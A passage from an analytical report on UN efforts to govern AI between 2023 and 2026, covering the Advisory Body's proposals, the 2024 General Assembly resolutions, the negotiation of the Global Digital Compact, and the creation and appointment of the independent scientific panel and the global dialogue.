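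**A capacity development network** would link training and computing centres around the world, ideally with one or two in each region. Officials would learn how to govern AI, and researchers would get access to computing power, data and places to test their ideas, limited to what the centres and donors contributed. The members pointed out that developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters. They admitted that this was a rough measure, since most clusters on the list they used lacked the chips that advanced AI needs. They envisioned a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share costs and equipment, spread across many sites.

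**A global fund for AI** would pay for much of this. The members estimated that it would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, which they put at less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The total includes gifts in kind, so a company could contribute computing time instead of cash. An independent board would distribute the money but could not require anyone to contribute.

That estimate was large for the UN, though small for the AI industry. The Joint SDG Fund, which pays for UN work on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, raised $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the estimate's lower figure of $350 million. Companies had given it $83,155 in total since 2017. But the advisory body's members knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, so $350 million would pay for only five such runs. They therefore did not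 promise access to frontier-scale computing, and wanted the proposed fund to support small and medium-sized models, for example to train farmers in their own language.

**A global AI data framework** would cover the data developers use to train AI. The members called this market a "wild west" in which companies took what they could or signed exclusive deals. Around half of the leading health data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws that countries can copy, would lead work on common definitions and model contracts. It would also promote data trusts, in which people pool their data and trustees decide who may use it, on terms the owners set. The framework would not create new rights or need to be binding.

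The Advisory Body's members proposed an AI office in the UN Secretariat to support their other recommendations. In a February 2024 survey, 44 UN entities reported a total of 50 documents on AI governance, but no entity covered the whole subject. The office would be small, report to the Secretary-General and borrow staff from other parts of the UN. It could advise and coordinate but not give orders. The members suggested that in its first year the office, which had no budget, send states quarterly reports, draw up a plan for the fund, and work on how countries set risk thresholds for AI.

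### Why not an agency?

Guterres had allowed the body to propose something much stronger. Under its terms of reference, its second report could make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. The members considered an agency and decided against recommending one.

The members gave political reasons first. Their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. States would also need to agree on treaty obligations before an agency could enforce any. Some civil society groups had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth", but the members chose what they thought the UN could achieve within a year.

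The members also doubted the comparison between AI and nuclear power. Under the IAEA, states accept inspections and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. This bargain works partly because nuclear weapons need particular materials, are expensive and are hard to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and AI's strongest capabilities were spread across companies as well as states.

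This holds for cheap AI weapons, but much less for frontier models. Training one takes an enormous number of specialised chips, and a few firms dominate the supply. The members partly conceded the point in a footnote, observing that a given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced ones, arguably the most important to control, get more expensive. An agency that checked only the largest training runs would have had a more manageable job than the agency the members rejected.

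They did say when they would reconsider. An agency might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, and they gave three possible triggers:

- the prospect that someone would develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was not present in the systems of the time

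In that case, they suggested that the agency could set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Until then, the scientific panel could commission research on the question, and states could share information about incidents through the dialogue.

The weak point is that nobody has the job of deciding whether a trigger has been met. "The prospect of" an uncontrollable system is also a very low bar, since many researchers believed in 2024 that companies were heading towards one. The members accepted that waiting for a threat to appear might make the response too late, but still left the decision with member states. Guterres welcomed the outcome in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, although he had spoken warmly of an agency fourteen months earlier.

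### Companies, frontier risk and enforcement

At least four of the 39 members worked for large technology companies, including one of the co-chairs. Members served in a personal capacity, but this did not end their financial ties to their employers. Kaye had wondered whether the members would follow their argument about concentrated power to its conclusion or hesitate when the most powerful resisted. None of their seven recommendations would have required companies to do anything.

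The executives were a small minority of the members, AI companies did not fund the work, and it would have been strange to write about the industry without anyone who knew it from the inside. The text is also fairly harsh about companies, describing their decisions as unaccountable. The mild recommendations could reflect company influence, but the reluctance of states would have produced much the same result, and the published record is not enough to tell which was responsible.

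The final report has little on frontier AI risk. The members chose to concentrate on near-term risks. The report mentions that some people they consulted feared human extinction, and a footnote cites the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Another footnote raises the possibility of a debate on prohibiting uncontrollable systems. Kaye had praised the interim report for turning away from what he saw as science-fiction talk about the end of civilisation, and the harms the members put first were the ones that most of their experts worried about.

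Still, three-quarters of those experts expected progress to speed up. If the Advisory Body believed them, it should have spent more of its year on the systems that were about to arrive.

The third complaint is that nothing in the package is binding. One reply is that the members could not propose much, because their terms of reference required them to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". They did ask for binding law on autonomous weapons, where 120 states already supported a treaty, and urged governments to finish it by 2026.

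The advisory body also argued that rules can work without a treaty, citing the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force's members review one another, and a country that falls short damages its reputation. It is a good example, but the advisory body's seven recommendations contain no peer review and no penalty for ignoring them. The task force also began as a small club, set up by the G7 in 1989, of the kind the advisory body had criticised with its count of 118 countries.

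## 2024: Two resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

While the Advisory Body was working on its recommendations, diplomats in New York were negotiating three texts that the General Assembly adopted in 2024: a resolution on AI led by the United States, another led by China, and the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that Guterres had proposed three years earlier. None of them binds states, but a few clauses of the Compact assigned follow-up work to the Assembly or UN staff. The scientific panel and the yearly meeting on AI both originated in those clauses.

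### The American resolution of March

The United States and 54 other sponsors, including Japan, Kenya, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) on 11 March. The Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later as resolution 78/265. By then more than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, and China was one of them.

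The American representative told the Assembly that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. She talked about false content in an election year and about what AI could do for medicine, disaster warnings and poor countries.

Much of the resolution is about development. The part relevant to frontier AI is a list of 17 kinds of measures that the Assembly "encourages" states to take, including testing AI systems for risks before deployment, letting users and outsiders report flaws and incidents, investing in physical and digital security, and labelling AI-generated content. Seven American companies had promised the White House very similar things in July 2023. The United States was in effect asking the world to endorse what its own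 firms had already volunteered to do, so it gave up almost nothing by proposing the resolution.

The list also comes with a double hedge. States should act "where appropriate", and in line with their own priorities and circumstances.

In the resolution's firmest sentence, the Assembly calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot be operated lawfully under international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution doesn't name any such systems or assign anyone to identify them, so each government is left to judge its own conduct.

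In resolution 78/265, the Assembly set no deadline, created no body and did not ask the Secretary-General to report on whether anyone had acted. A government that adopts safety tests has no particular reason to mention the resolution, so its uptake is very hard to trace.

### The Chinese resolution of July

On 1 July the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) that China led the resolution through four rounds of consultations and that more than 140 countries backed it. The United States supported the resolution.

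In this resolution the Assembly encourages richer countries, and developing countries that can afford it, to offer training, technical help, joint laboratories and AI centres, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase meaning that no owner has to hand anything over. It also encourages developing countries to include AI in their national development plans. One clause required the Secretary-General to report, using existing resources, on the obstacles developing countries face, during the session that opened in September 2025.

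China also had its own interest in the text. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which can be read as a complaint about the chip controls. The same phrase appears in the American resolution as part of a long paragraph on competition, but the Chinese negotiators secured a separate paragraph for it.

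The two resolutions overlap heavily. Both open their numbered paragraphs with the same promise to bridge digital divides, and both exclude military AI. Unlike the American resolution, the Chinese one has nothing in its numbered paragraphs on testing AI systems before release, reporting incidents or securing the systems. It endorses the UN's "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation, whereas the American text emphasizes each country's "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". The United States seems to have wanted other countries to adopt compatible safety practices without a global regulator. China seems to have wanted influence among developing countries, open access to technology, and a larger role for the UN, where those countries have most of the votes.

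Any state could have objected to either text, so the wording is weak evidence of how strongly either government held these aims. Neither government accepted any limit on its own developers.

### How the Compact's AI section shrank

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia ran the talks on the Global Digital Compact as "co-facilitators", diplomats who draft a text and look for a version everyone can accept. Their first full version, the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), came out on 1 April. In an early round, many delegations preferred strengthening existing bodies to creating new ones and asked what an AI fund would add, according to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*.

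Three revisions followed by mid-July. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) reproduces the May text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June is the second revision, and the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) is the third. The AI section changed like this:

| | 1 April | May | 26 June | 11 July | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by the scientific panel | Every six months, with early warnings if necessary | No interval | Yearly | No interval | No interval |
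| Talks on AI governance | Yearly, for experts from governments, companies and civil society | Yearly, for government experts | Yearly, for member states | Governments and others, no interval | Governments and others, no interval |
| Money | Fund with a $100 million target in 2025 | Fund with $100 million in 2025 | Fund, no sum | "Financing options" | "Voluntary financing options" |
| The UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Vital" | "Critical" | "Important" | "Important" |

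The most important change for frontier AI, though harder to see, was to the wording on safety. Under the April, May and June drafts, states would have worked towards compatible "safety standards" and "risk management". The July draft replaced this with "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", which the Assembly adopted. The April draft also asked the yearly dialogue to promote safety standards from the AI safety summits, and listed government AI safety institutes among the participants. The May draft dropped both provisions.

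A few clauses got stronger. In June the co-facilitators added a promise to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems, which stayed in the final text. Between July and September they went from inviting the Secretary-General to work on financing to requesting that he do so, and they told him to take account of the Advisory Body's idea of a global fund.

The same thing happened outside the AI section. eTrade for all's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, a notice of a book on the negotiations, reports that the number of concrete targets fell as the drafts advanced. When negotiators were stuck, they often reused "agreed language", phrases that states had already accepted in earlier UN documents. This settles disputes quickly, but it leaves a text on a new technology with many sentences written about older ones.

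### The objections

On 12 July the co-facilitators put the third revision under a "silence procedure", meaning it would count as agreed unless a state objected before 3 p.m. on 16 July. Many objected. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a post on an analyst's blog, lists the European Union, the G77 group of developing countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among them. Only member states could then negotiate, and only on the passages that had drawn objections, as a participant explained on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

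The co-facilitators had published the earlier drafts, but this one became public through a leak. Civil society groups that had followed the process for two years complained about this in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). Leaving the draft unpublished was awkward because the text praises the participation of "all stakeholders", and it happened at the stage when the AI section lost most of its detail.

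A fourth revision went out under the silence procedure on 27 August, and states objected within two days. Surasky (2024), a blogger who followed the talks, names the objectors as Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India. Some wanted a sentence requiring technology companies to respect the laws of the countries where they operate. Some also wanted the Compact to prohibit "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that a country imposes without the Security Council's approval. Surasky thought the second demand highly disruptive and unnecessary. By this point, the main dispute was no longer about AI.

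The co-facilitators gave up on full agreement. Surasky found that the text they issued on 9 September differed from the August version in only one paragraph, although states had commented on more than twenty. The text went to the Summit of the Future without consensus.

### Russia's amendment

The Assembly met on 22 September to adopt the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement, with the Compact as an annex. Russia asked for a delay and then proposed an amendment to the Pact. According to the United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, the amendment would have added language on UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State" and on avoiding duplicated work. The Charter already contains the rule on intervention, so the amendment would have changed little in law. Its main effect would have been to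 reopen the text in front of heads of government.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. If such a motion passes, delegates do not vote on the proposal. Mexico supported the motion and pointed out that Russia had not raised the amendment during the negotiations. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, called the motion a manoeuvre and blamed Western states for refusing to negotiate in good faith. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both, TASS reported.

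The 143 votes therefore do not measure support for the Compact's AI section. They do show that African states, which had the most to gain from new AI forums, were willing to defend the package in public.

### What the Compact sets in motion on AI

ITU's page *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* contains the Compact's adopted AI paragraphs. The table lists them, and two related clauses from elsewhere in the Compact, beside the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. Several deadlines refer to the Assembly's 79th session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025.

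| The Advisory Body's proposal | The Compact's clause | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with yearly reports | "Establish" a panel | Assembly, after negotiations led by two appointed states | Start of negotiations: 79th session. Panel: none |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | "Initiate" a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings | As for the panel | As for the panel |
| Global fund of $350 million to $1 billion a year | "Request" for voluntary financing options | Secretary-General | 79th session |
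| Standards exchange | "Call on" standards organisations to work together | Nobody in particular | None |
| Capacity development network | "Encourage" partnerships on training, data and computing power | Nobody in particular | None |
| Global AI data framework | Working group on data governance | A UN commission on science and technology | Report by the 2026–27 session |
| AI office in the Secretariat | "Request" for a proposal for a digital office | Secretary-General | 79th session |

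As in other General Assembly texts, provisions that used "establish", "initiate" or "request" created tasks for people or bodies within the UN. Governments and standards bodies could ignore those that used "call on" or "encourage".

The clauses on the panel and the dialogue were firm, but their deadline applied only to appointing the two states that would lead talks on the terms. The Assembly had no deadline for agreeing on those terms and could have debated them for years. It adopted them on 26 August 2025, about two weeks before the session closed.

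States also removed a link between the two bodies. Under the July draft, the panel's work "could" inform the dialogue, but the adopted clause on the dialogue does not mention the panel. That left negotiators in 2025 to decide whether governments would have to consider the science before holding their discussions.

The Compact's clauses match the Advisory Body's proposals more likely because the two documents developed together than because states worked from the Advisory Body's final report. Gill's office supported both processes, and the Advisory Body's interim report was already public. The Compact's zero draft contained the panel, the dialogue and the fund in April. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) reports that the final report's recommendations leaked on 2 July. The report itself came out on 19 September 2024, three days before the summit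 and ten days after the last change to the Compact. It deserves some credit for the financing clause, which mentions the fund by name, but rather less for the others.

The largest retreat was on funding. The zero draft's $100 million was already less than a third of the Advisory Body's lowest yearly estimate, and the adopted text contains no figure. Financing remained in dispute throughout the talks, according to *Global Digital Compact* (2025) by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

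### What the Compact asks of companies

The Compact's direct requests to AI companies are in its section on online safety and information. The AI section includes only a general appeal for private investment in capacity building. States call on technology companies to develop "accountability frameworks" with governments and others, which would define who is responsible for what and lead to public reports that outsiders could audit. States also call on developers to explain publicly how they counter harm from AI-generated content, for instance by building safeguards into model training and by labelling or watermarking their models' output.

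The phrase about safeguards in training is the closest states came to telling frontier developers how to build a model. But it is meant to prevent hate speech, discrimination and similar harms. A company could satisfy it without checking whether its model can evade human control or help someone build a weapon.

Companies can also endorse the Compact as a whole. States invited them to do so, along with international and regional organisations, universities, engineers and civil society groups, and asked the Secretary-General to set up a procedure and make it public from December 2024. Endorsement is voluntary, and the Compact does not specify what a company commits to by endorsing, set criteria for who can endorse, or provide for removing a company that ignores it.

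Under the Compact's zero draft, the Secretary-General would have opened an online portal within a year, where states and "participating stakeholders" could report annually on what they had done, including any money they had pledged. These reports would have been voluntary too, but outsiders could have used them to compare endorsers' promises with their later conduct. The May draft omitted the portal, so a company can now endorse the Compact without reporting on what it does afterwards.

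### Only non-military AI

All three 2024 texts exclude military AI. The American resolution defines "AI systems" as systems in the non-military domain. In the Chinese resolution, the Assembly notes that the text "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. States also limited the Compact's commitments to the non-military domain, and in July 2025 negotiators at the UN General Assembly included the same limit in their draft terms for the panel and the dialogue.

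States probably would not have reached agreement without the exclusion. No major military power wants 193 states discussing its weapons in an open forum, and diplomats were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

Frontier AI makes the line between civilian and military AI hard to draw. A company can sell the same general-purpose model, with the same ability to find flaws in software, to a hospital and to a defence ministry. On a plain reading, the UN bodies may study how such a model behaves and how its developer tests it, but not what an army does with it. The line is least clear for a model that a government trains or commissions for security purposes. An accident with that model could harm people far from any battlefield, and the government could still argue that it is outside the panel's remit.

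### How states will check progress

Under the zero draft, besides the portal, the Secretary-General would have published a progress report every year from 2025, and ministers or leaders would have met every two years to review the Compact and agree on a declaration. In the version states adopted, two steps remained. The Secretary-General had to draw up an "implementation map" of who was contributing what and include it in his report for the 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a pair of UN summits on the internet held in 2003 and 2005. The Assembly will also hold one high-level review, based on a progress report from the Secretary-General, during the session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028.

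The review of the AI section will come three years or more after its adoption, which is a long time for frontier AI. About the same amount of time passed between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2025.

Official tracking of progress on AI is also thin. ITU's page on the AI objective reproduces the paragraphs but does not report progress on any of them. The implementation map is designed to collect contributions, so it can show that an agency ran a course but not whether an official did anything differently afterwards.

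The clauses with dates are easier to check, and their record on output is good. Talks on the panel and the dialogue began and ended within the 79th session, Guterres produced his report on financing options (IISD, 2025), and the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The clauses on standards and partnerships have no date, responsible body or measure of success, so the 2027 review probably won't show whether they succeeded or failed.

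The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation that welcomed the Compact, was reassured that its goals were "quantifiable and measurable". That may be fair for internet access, where the drafts had targets for connection speeds and prices. The only number in the AI section was the $100 million, which had been removed by June.

### Was it worth the price?

Reaching agreement on the Compact took more than a year and a half of consultation and negotiation and meant dropping most of the detail. Supporters focus on what remained. Wainaina and Marani (2024), who had pressed for the Compact to address gaps in AI governance, considered the final version a significant step forward. The South Centre's assessment calls the new forums one of the Compact's "marquee features", an emphasis one would expect from developing countries that had been outside most earlier talks on AI.

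Critics have criticized both the process and the substance of the Compact. Komaitis (2024), in *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact*, described global negotiations on internet governance as "convoluted" and "out of reach". Bot Populi (2024), writing from the left while the August draft was still under negotiation, argued that states were sliding back to a market-led model that had already failed to spread the gains from digital technology. Diplomats called the wider Pact "lukewarm" and "disappointing", according to TAG24's *UN adopts pact promising to build "brighter future" for humanity*.

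The panel and the dialogue did not legally need the Compact, since the Assembly can create such bodies by an ordinary resolution and did so in August 2025. The best argument that the Compact mattered is its timing. The American government that accepted it left office four months later, and its successor was far less friendly to global rules on AI. By then, governments had already agreed in principle to create both bodies and had only the terms left to negotiate. The new American government let the 2025 resolution pass without asking for a vote, so it might have tolerated a modest panel anyway. I still think a new proposal in 2025 would have had a harder time than one that 193 governments had already let through.

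The bargain looks worse for frontier AI. It provides for a panel that may study the most capable systems and a meeting where governments may discuss them, but the drafts up to June would also have committed states to work towards compatible safety standards and risk management. That commitment would have given the meeting a definite task.

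## 2025–2026: Creating the scientific panel and the dialogue

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks on the scientific panel and yearly dialogue that states had promised in the Compact. Their ambassadors, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, chaired the first meeting on 17 January 2025, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They issued a zero draft in March and four revisions by mid-July. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists twelve rounds of talks with member states and two sessions for everyone else.

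The main dispute was over how much influence governments should have over the scientists. The 134 developing countries of the Group of 77 (G77), whose statements China usually joins, wanted governments to have formal seats above the experts. The European Union and other rich countries wanted a panel that no government could steer. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the talks. Oweke, who negotiated for the G77 before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

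### Who chooses the scientists

In February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", the UN's climate panel. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a bureau to run the work, and independent scientists would write the reports. The co-facilitators proposed a simpler arrangement in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), with a selection committee overseeing an open call for experts. Two weeks later the Group of 77 rejected the committee as unnecessary, since states would elect the bureau themselves.

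The method then changed several times. The first two rows below are based on *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), summaries by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The other rows are based on the drafts themselves.

| Text | Who chooses the experts | How governments reach the panel |
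|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts | The Assembly elects 40 advisers, who contribute to the reports |
| 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, appoints 40 experts | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the panel input |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list" of 40, considering states' nominations, and the Assembly appoints them | One discussion a year in the Assembly |
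| 24 June | As before, with at most two experts of one nationality | Up to two discussions a year |
| 17 July | As before, but with no mention of states' nominations and a limit of two experts per employer or institution instead of per nationality | Up to two discussions a year |
| 26 August (adopted) | The Secretary-General recommends 40, with "due consideration" to states' nominations and both limits, and the Assembly appoints them | Up to two discussions a year |

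The May draft gave governments the most power. The June draft that replaced it 20 days later had little support. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, criticised the June method as too centred on states. The article also reports that the G77 and China could not support the draft because they wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies.

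A week later, the co-facilitators' next draft, the UN General Assembly text of 24 June, included several things the G77 wanted. A new paragraph linked both bodies to capacity building, and donors would have to make their contributions public, as the G77 had asked. These changes appear to have been made to win the G77's support.

On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated what they hoped was the final draft and gave states until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The text changed again before adoption. Its most obvious gain for the Group of 77 (G77) was the return of "due consideration" for states' nominations. This was a fairly weak promise, since the Secretary-General can consider a name and still leave it out. The G77 joined the consensus on 26 August, saying that it had shown "considerable flexibility".

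### Keeping companies at a distance

According to Oweke, governments broadly agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. The protection they chose was less strict than several alternatives. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, recommended experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that a coalition of campaigners wanted to exclude anyone with industry backing.

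States settled on disclosure of interests. In the draft of 4 June, the UN General Assembly only "encourages" candidates to declare their interests, but from 24 June disclosure was compulsory. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must keep their declarations up to date.

The resolution does not bar anyone because of a declared interest, assign anyone to check the declarations, or require the UN to publish them. Its strongest protection against conflicts of interest is the limit of two members from any one employer. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, about the same share as on the Advisory Body.

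Disclosure does little to reassure outsiders who cannot read the declarations, and in 2026 a separate dispute arose over whether the panel was independent in practice.

### What the panel may study

The co-facilitators' February paper included "horizon scanning", early warnings about fast-moving AI and new research on countries' capacity gaps among the panel's tasks. The G77 also wanted the panel to commission studies where evidence was missing. The adopted resolution includes none of this and limits members to summarising and analysing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

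The zero draft had also listed AI's "capabilities" as a subject, according to the copy in comments by the business organisation ICC (2025), but the word was gone by May. This probably makes little difference, because assessing a model's risks requires asking what it can do.

The restriction to existing research matters more for frontier AI. The panel has no right to test models or see companies' internal results. If a company keeps a dangerous failure to itself, the members will learn of it only if someone tells them. They may consult outside experts informally, so insiders can speak to them but don't have to.

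The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, already covered many of the same topics. It assesses the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September 2025 that more than 100 independent experts were working on it, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The zero draft of the resolution called for the panel to "build on existing research", as quoted by CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies. The final resolution does not name any existing report. The panel's members later elected Bengio as one of their two co-chairs.

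### What the dialogue may decide

The G77 wanted the dialogue to have two tracks. Governments would discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, while academics, companies and civil society would give technical and ethical advice. The G77 expected the dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared frameworks. Global Partners Digital wanted all participants to have a meaningful role and warned against outcomes negotiated only by states.

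States agreed on one plenary meeting for everyone, with a segment for senior government representatives. The meeting lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The G77 had asked for a fixed location because moving the meeting would make it harder for poorer countries to take part.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on what the dialogue should produce. Under the May draft, the dialogue's co-chairs would have consulted on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt. The proposed outcome changed to a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact on 4 June, and to a separate Assembly resolution on 24 June. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July proposed a declaration that governments would negotiate and that companies and others could endorse.

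The adopted version is looser. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, scheduled for New York in May 2027, will consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas" of AI governance, which will feed into the Compact's review. The resolution commits governments to seek agreement on substance only in these consultations. Otherwise, the co-chairs write a summary of each meeting.

### The office behind the panel

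The zero draft named three organisations whose staff would support the two bodies, namely ITU, UNESCO and ODET, which had grown out of the technology envoy's office. By June the draft no longer named them, and the adopted text leaves the Secretary-General to arrange support from across the UN, including its Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

Oweke's explanation is that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that states were unwilling to trust ODET alone with the job. States wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics but stay out of the panel's procedures and findings.

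ODET serves the panel although the resolution does not mention it. It reports to the Secretary-General, so he could assign it the work under the general instruction he was given to provide staff. ODET may have more influence than governments intended. Oweke describes the panel's members as scattered around the world, meeting mostly online and largely unfamiliar with UN procedure, and such members depend heavily on whoever organises their work.

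### The rules that states adopted

The UN General Assembly resolution sets out the panel's life in this order:

1. The Secretary-General publishes selection criteria and an open call. Candidates declare their conflicts of interest when they are nominated.
2. He recommends 40 people for their expertise in AI and related fields, with a balance of regions and sexes. UN employees cannot serve.
3. The Assembly appoints them for three years, to serve in a personal capacity.
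4. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They may set up working groups.
5. They publish one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they think them necessary.
6. The co-chairs answer to the Assembly in up to two discussions a year and present the annual report at the dialogue.
7. The Assembly may decide whether and how both bodies continue when it reviews the Compact in 2027–28.

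The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for example, that companies' safety tests often miss a certain dangerous behaviour, and could compare the likely results of different rules, but it could not tell governments to ban the release of models that fail such tests.

Both bodies are limited to non-military AI.

### Speed and scrutiny

The IPCC also aims to inform policy without prescribing it, but governments are far more involved in its work. According to Oweke, they help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists remain responsible for the evidence and drafting. A plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval.

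Governments do none of this for the AI panel. Its members have to write their own procedures because states could not agree on detailed principles and, in Oweke's view, adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency.

The AI panel published its Preliminary Report less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and one at the UN's biodiversity panel takes about three. On the IPCC's schedule, the AI panel would have reported in 2032 or 2033, and much of its evidence would have come from models replaced long before.

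A long report cycle gives outsiders time to comment on drafts and authors time to respond. The resolution requires no outside review of the AI panel's drafts, so mistakes are more likely to be published. The risk is greater in the thematic briefs, which Oweke says get less scrutiny than the annual report. The yearly report at least lets the panel correct errors within twelve months.

Governments are also somewhat less committed to the AI panel's findings because its faster process does not require them to approve its reports. A government that has approved a summary line by line finds it awkward to disown the findings later, but any government can ignore one of the panel's reports without contradicting itself.

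Giving up government approval was probably still the right choice for frontier AI. The IPCC approves its summaries by consensus, and the same rule would let the United States or China hold up a sentence about its own companies. Oweke notes that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The lack of required outside review is harder to defend, since specialists could comment on a draft within a few weeks without involving governments.

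### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

Guterres had not yet opened the call for candidates when he spoke to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. The call closed on 31 October, according to IISD, so people had less than six weeks to apply. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that more than 2,600 people applied and that ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. States had removed these three organisations from the draft.

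Guterres announced his 40 names for the scientific panel on 4 February 2026, warning that AI was "moving at the speed of light" (Lennon, 2026). About one in 65 candidates made the list.

IISD (2026) says the list reflects a balance of regions and sexes. It includes people from Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Uganda, Iran, Russia, Israel and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. The United States and Germany each have two members, the most the rules allow. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara. Bengio, a specialist in AI, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who has studied the technology's effects on society.

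### The American objection

A month after the United States let the resolution pass, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He also dismissed the idea that "bureaucratic management" would help AI flourish. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the tone differed from earlier American statements. The United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI 18 months before.

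Kratsios doubted both the case for such rules and the UN's right to make them. He called existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, another Washington think tank. CSIS links his position to a policy of getting other countries to adopt American technology, standards and models of governance. At the same debate, Bengio said that scientists did not know how to build AI that would reliably follow instructions, and that humans might eventually lose control of it.

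On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names proposed for the panel. Its representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

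The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Another 72 states did not vote, so only about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour.

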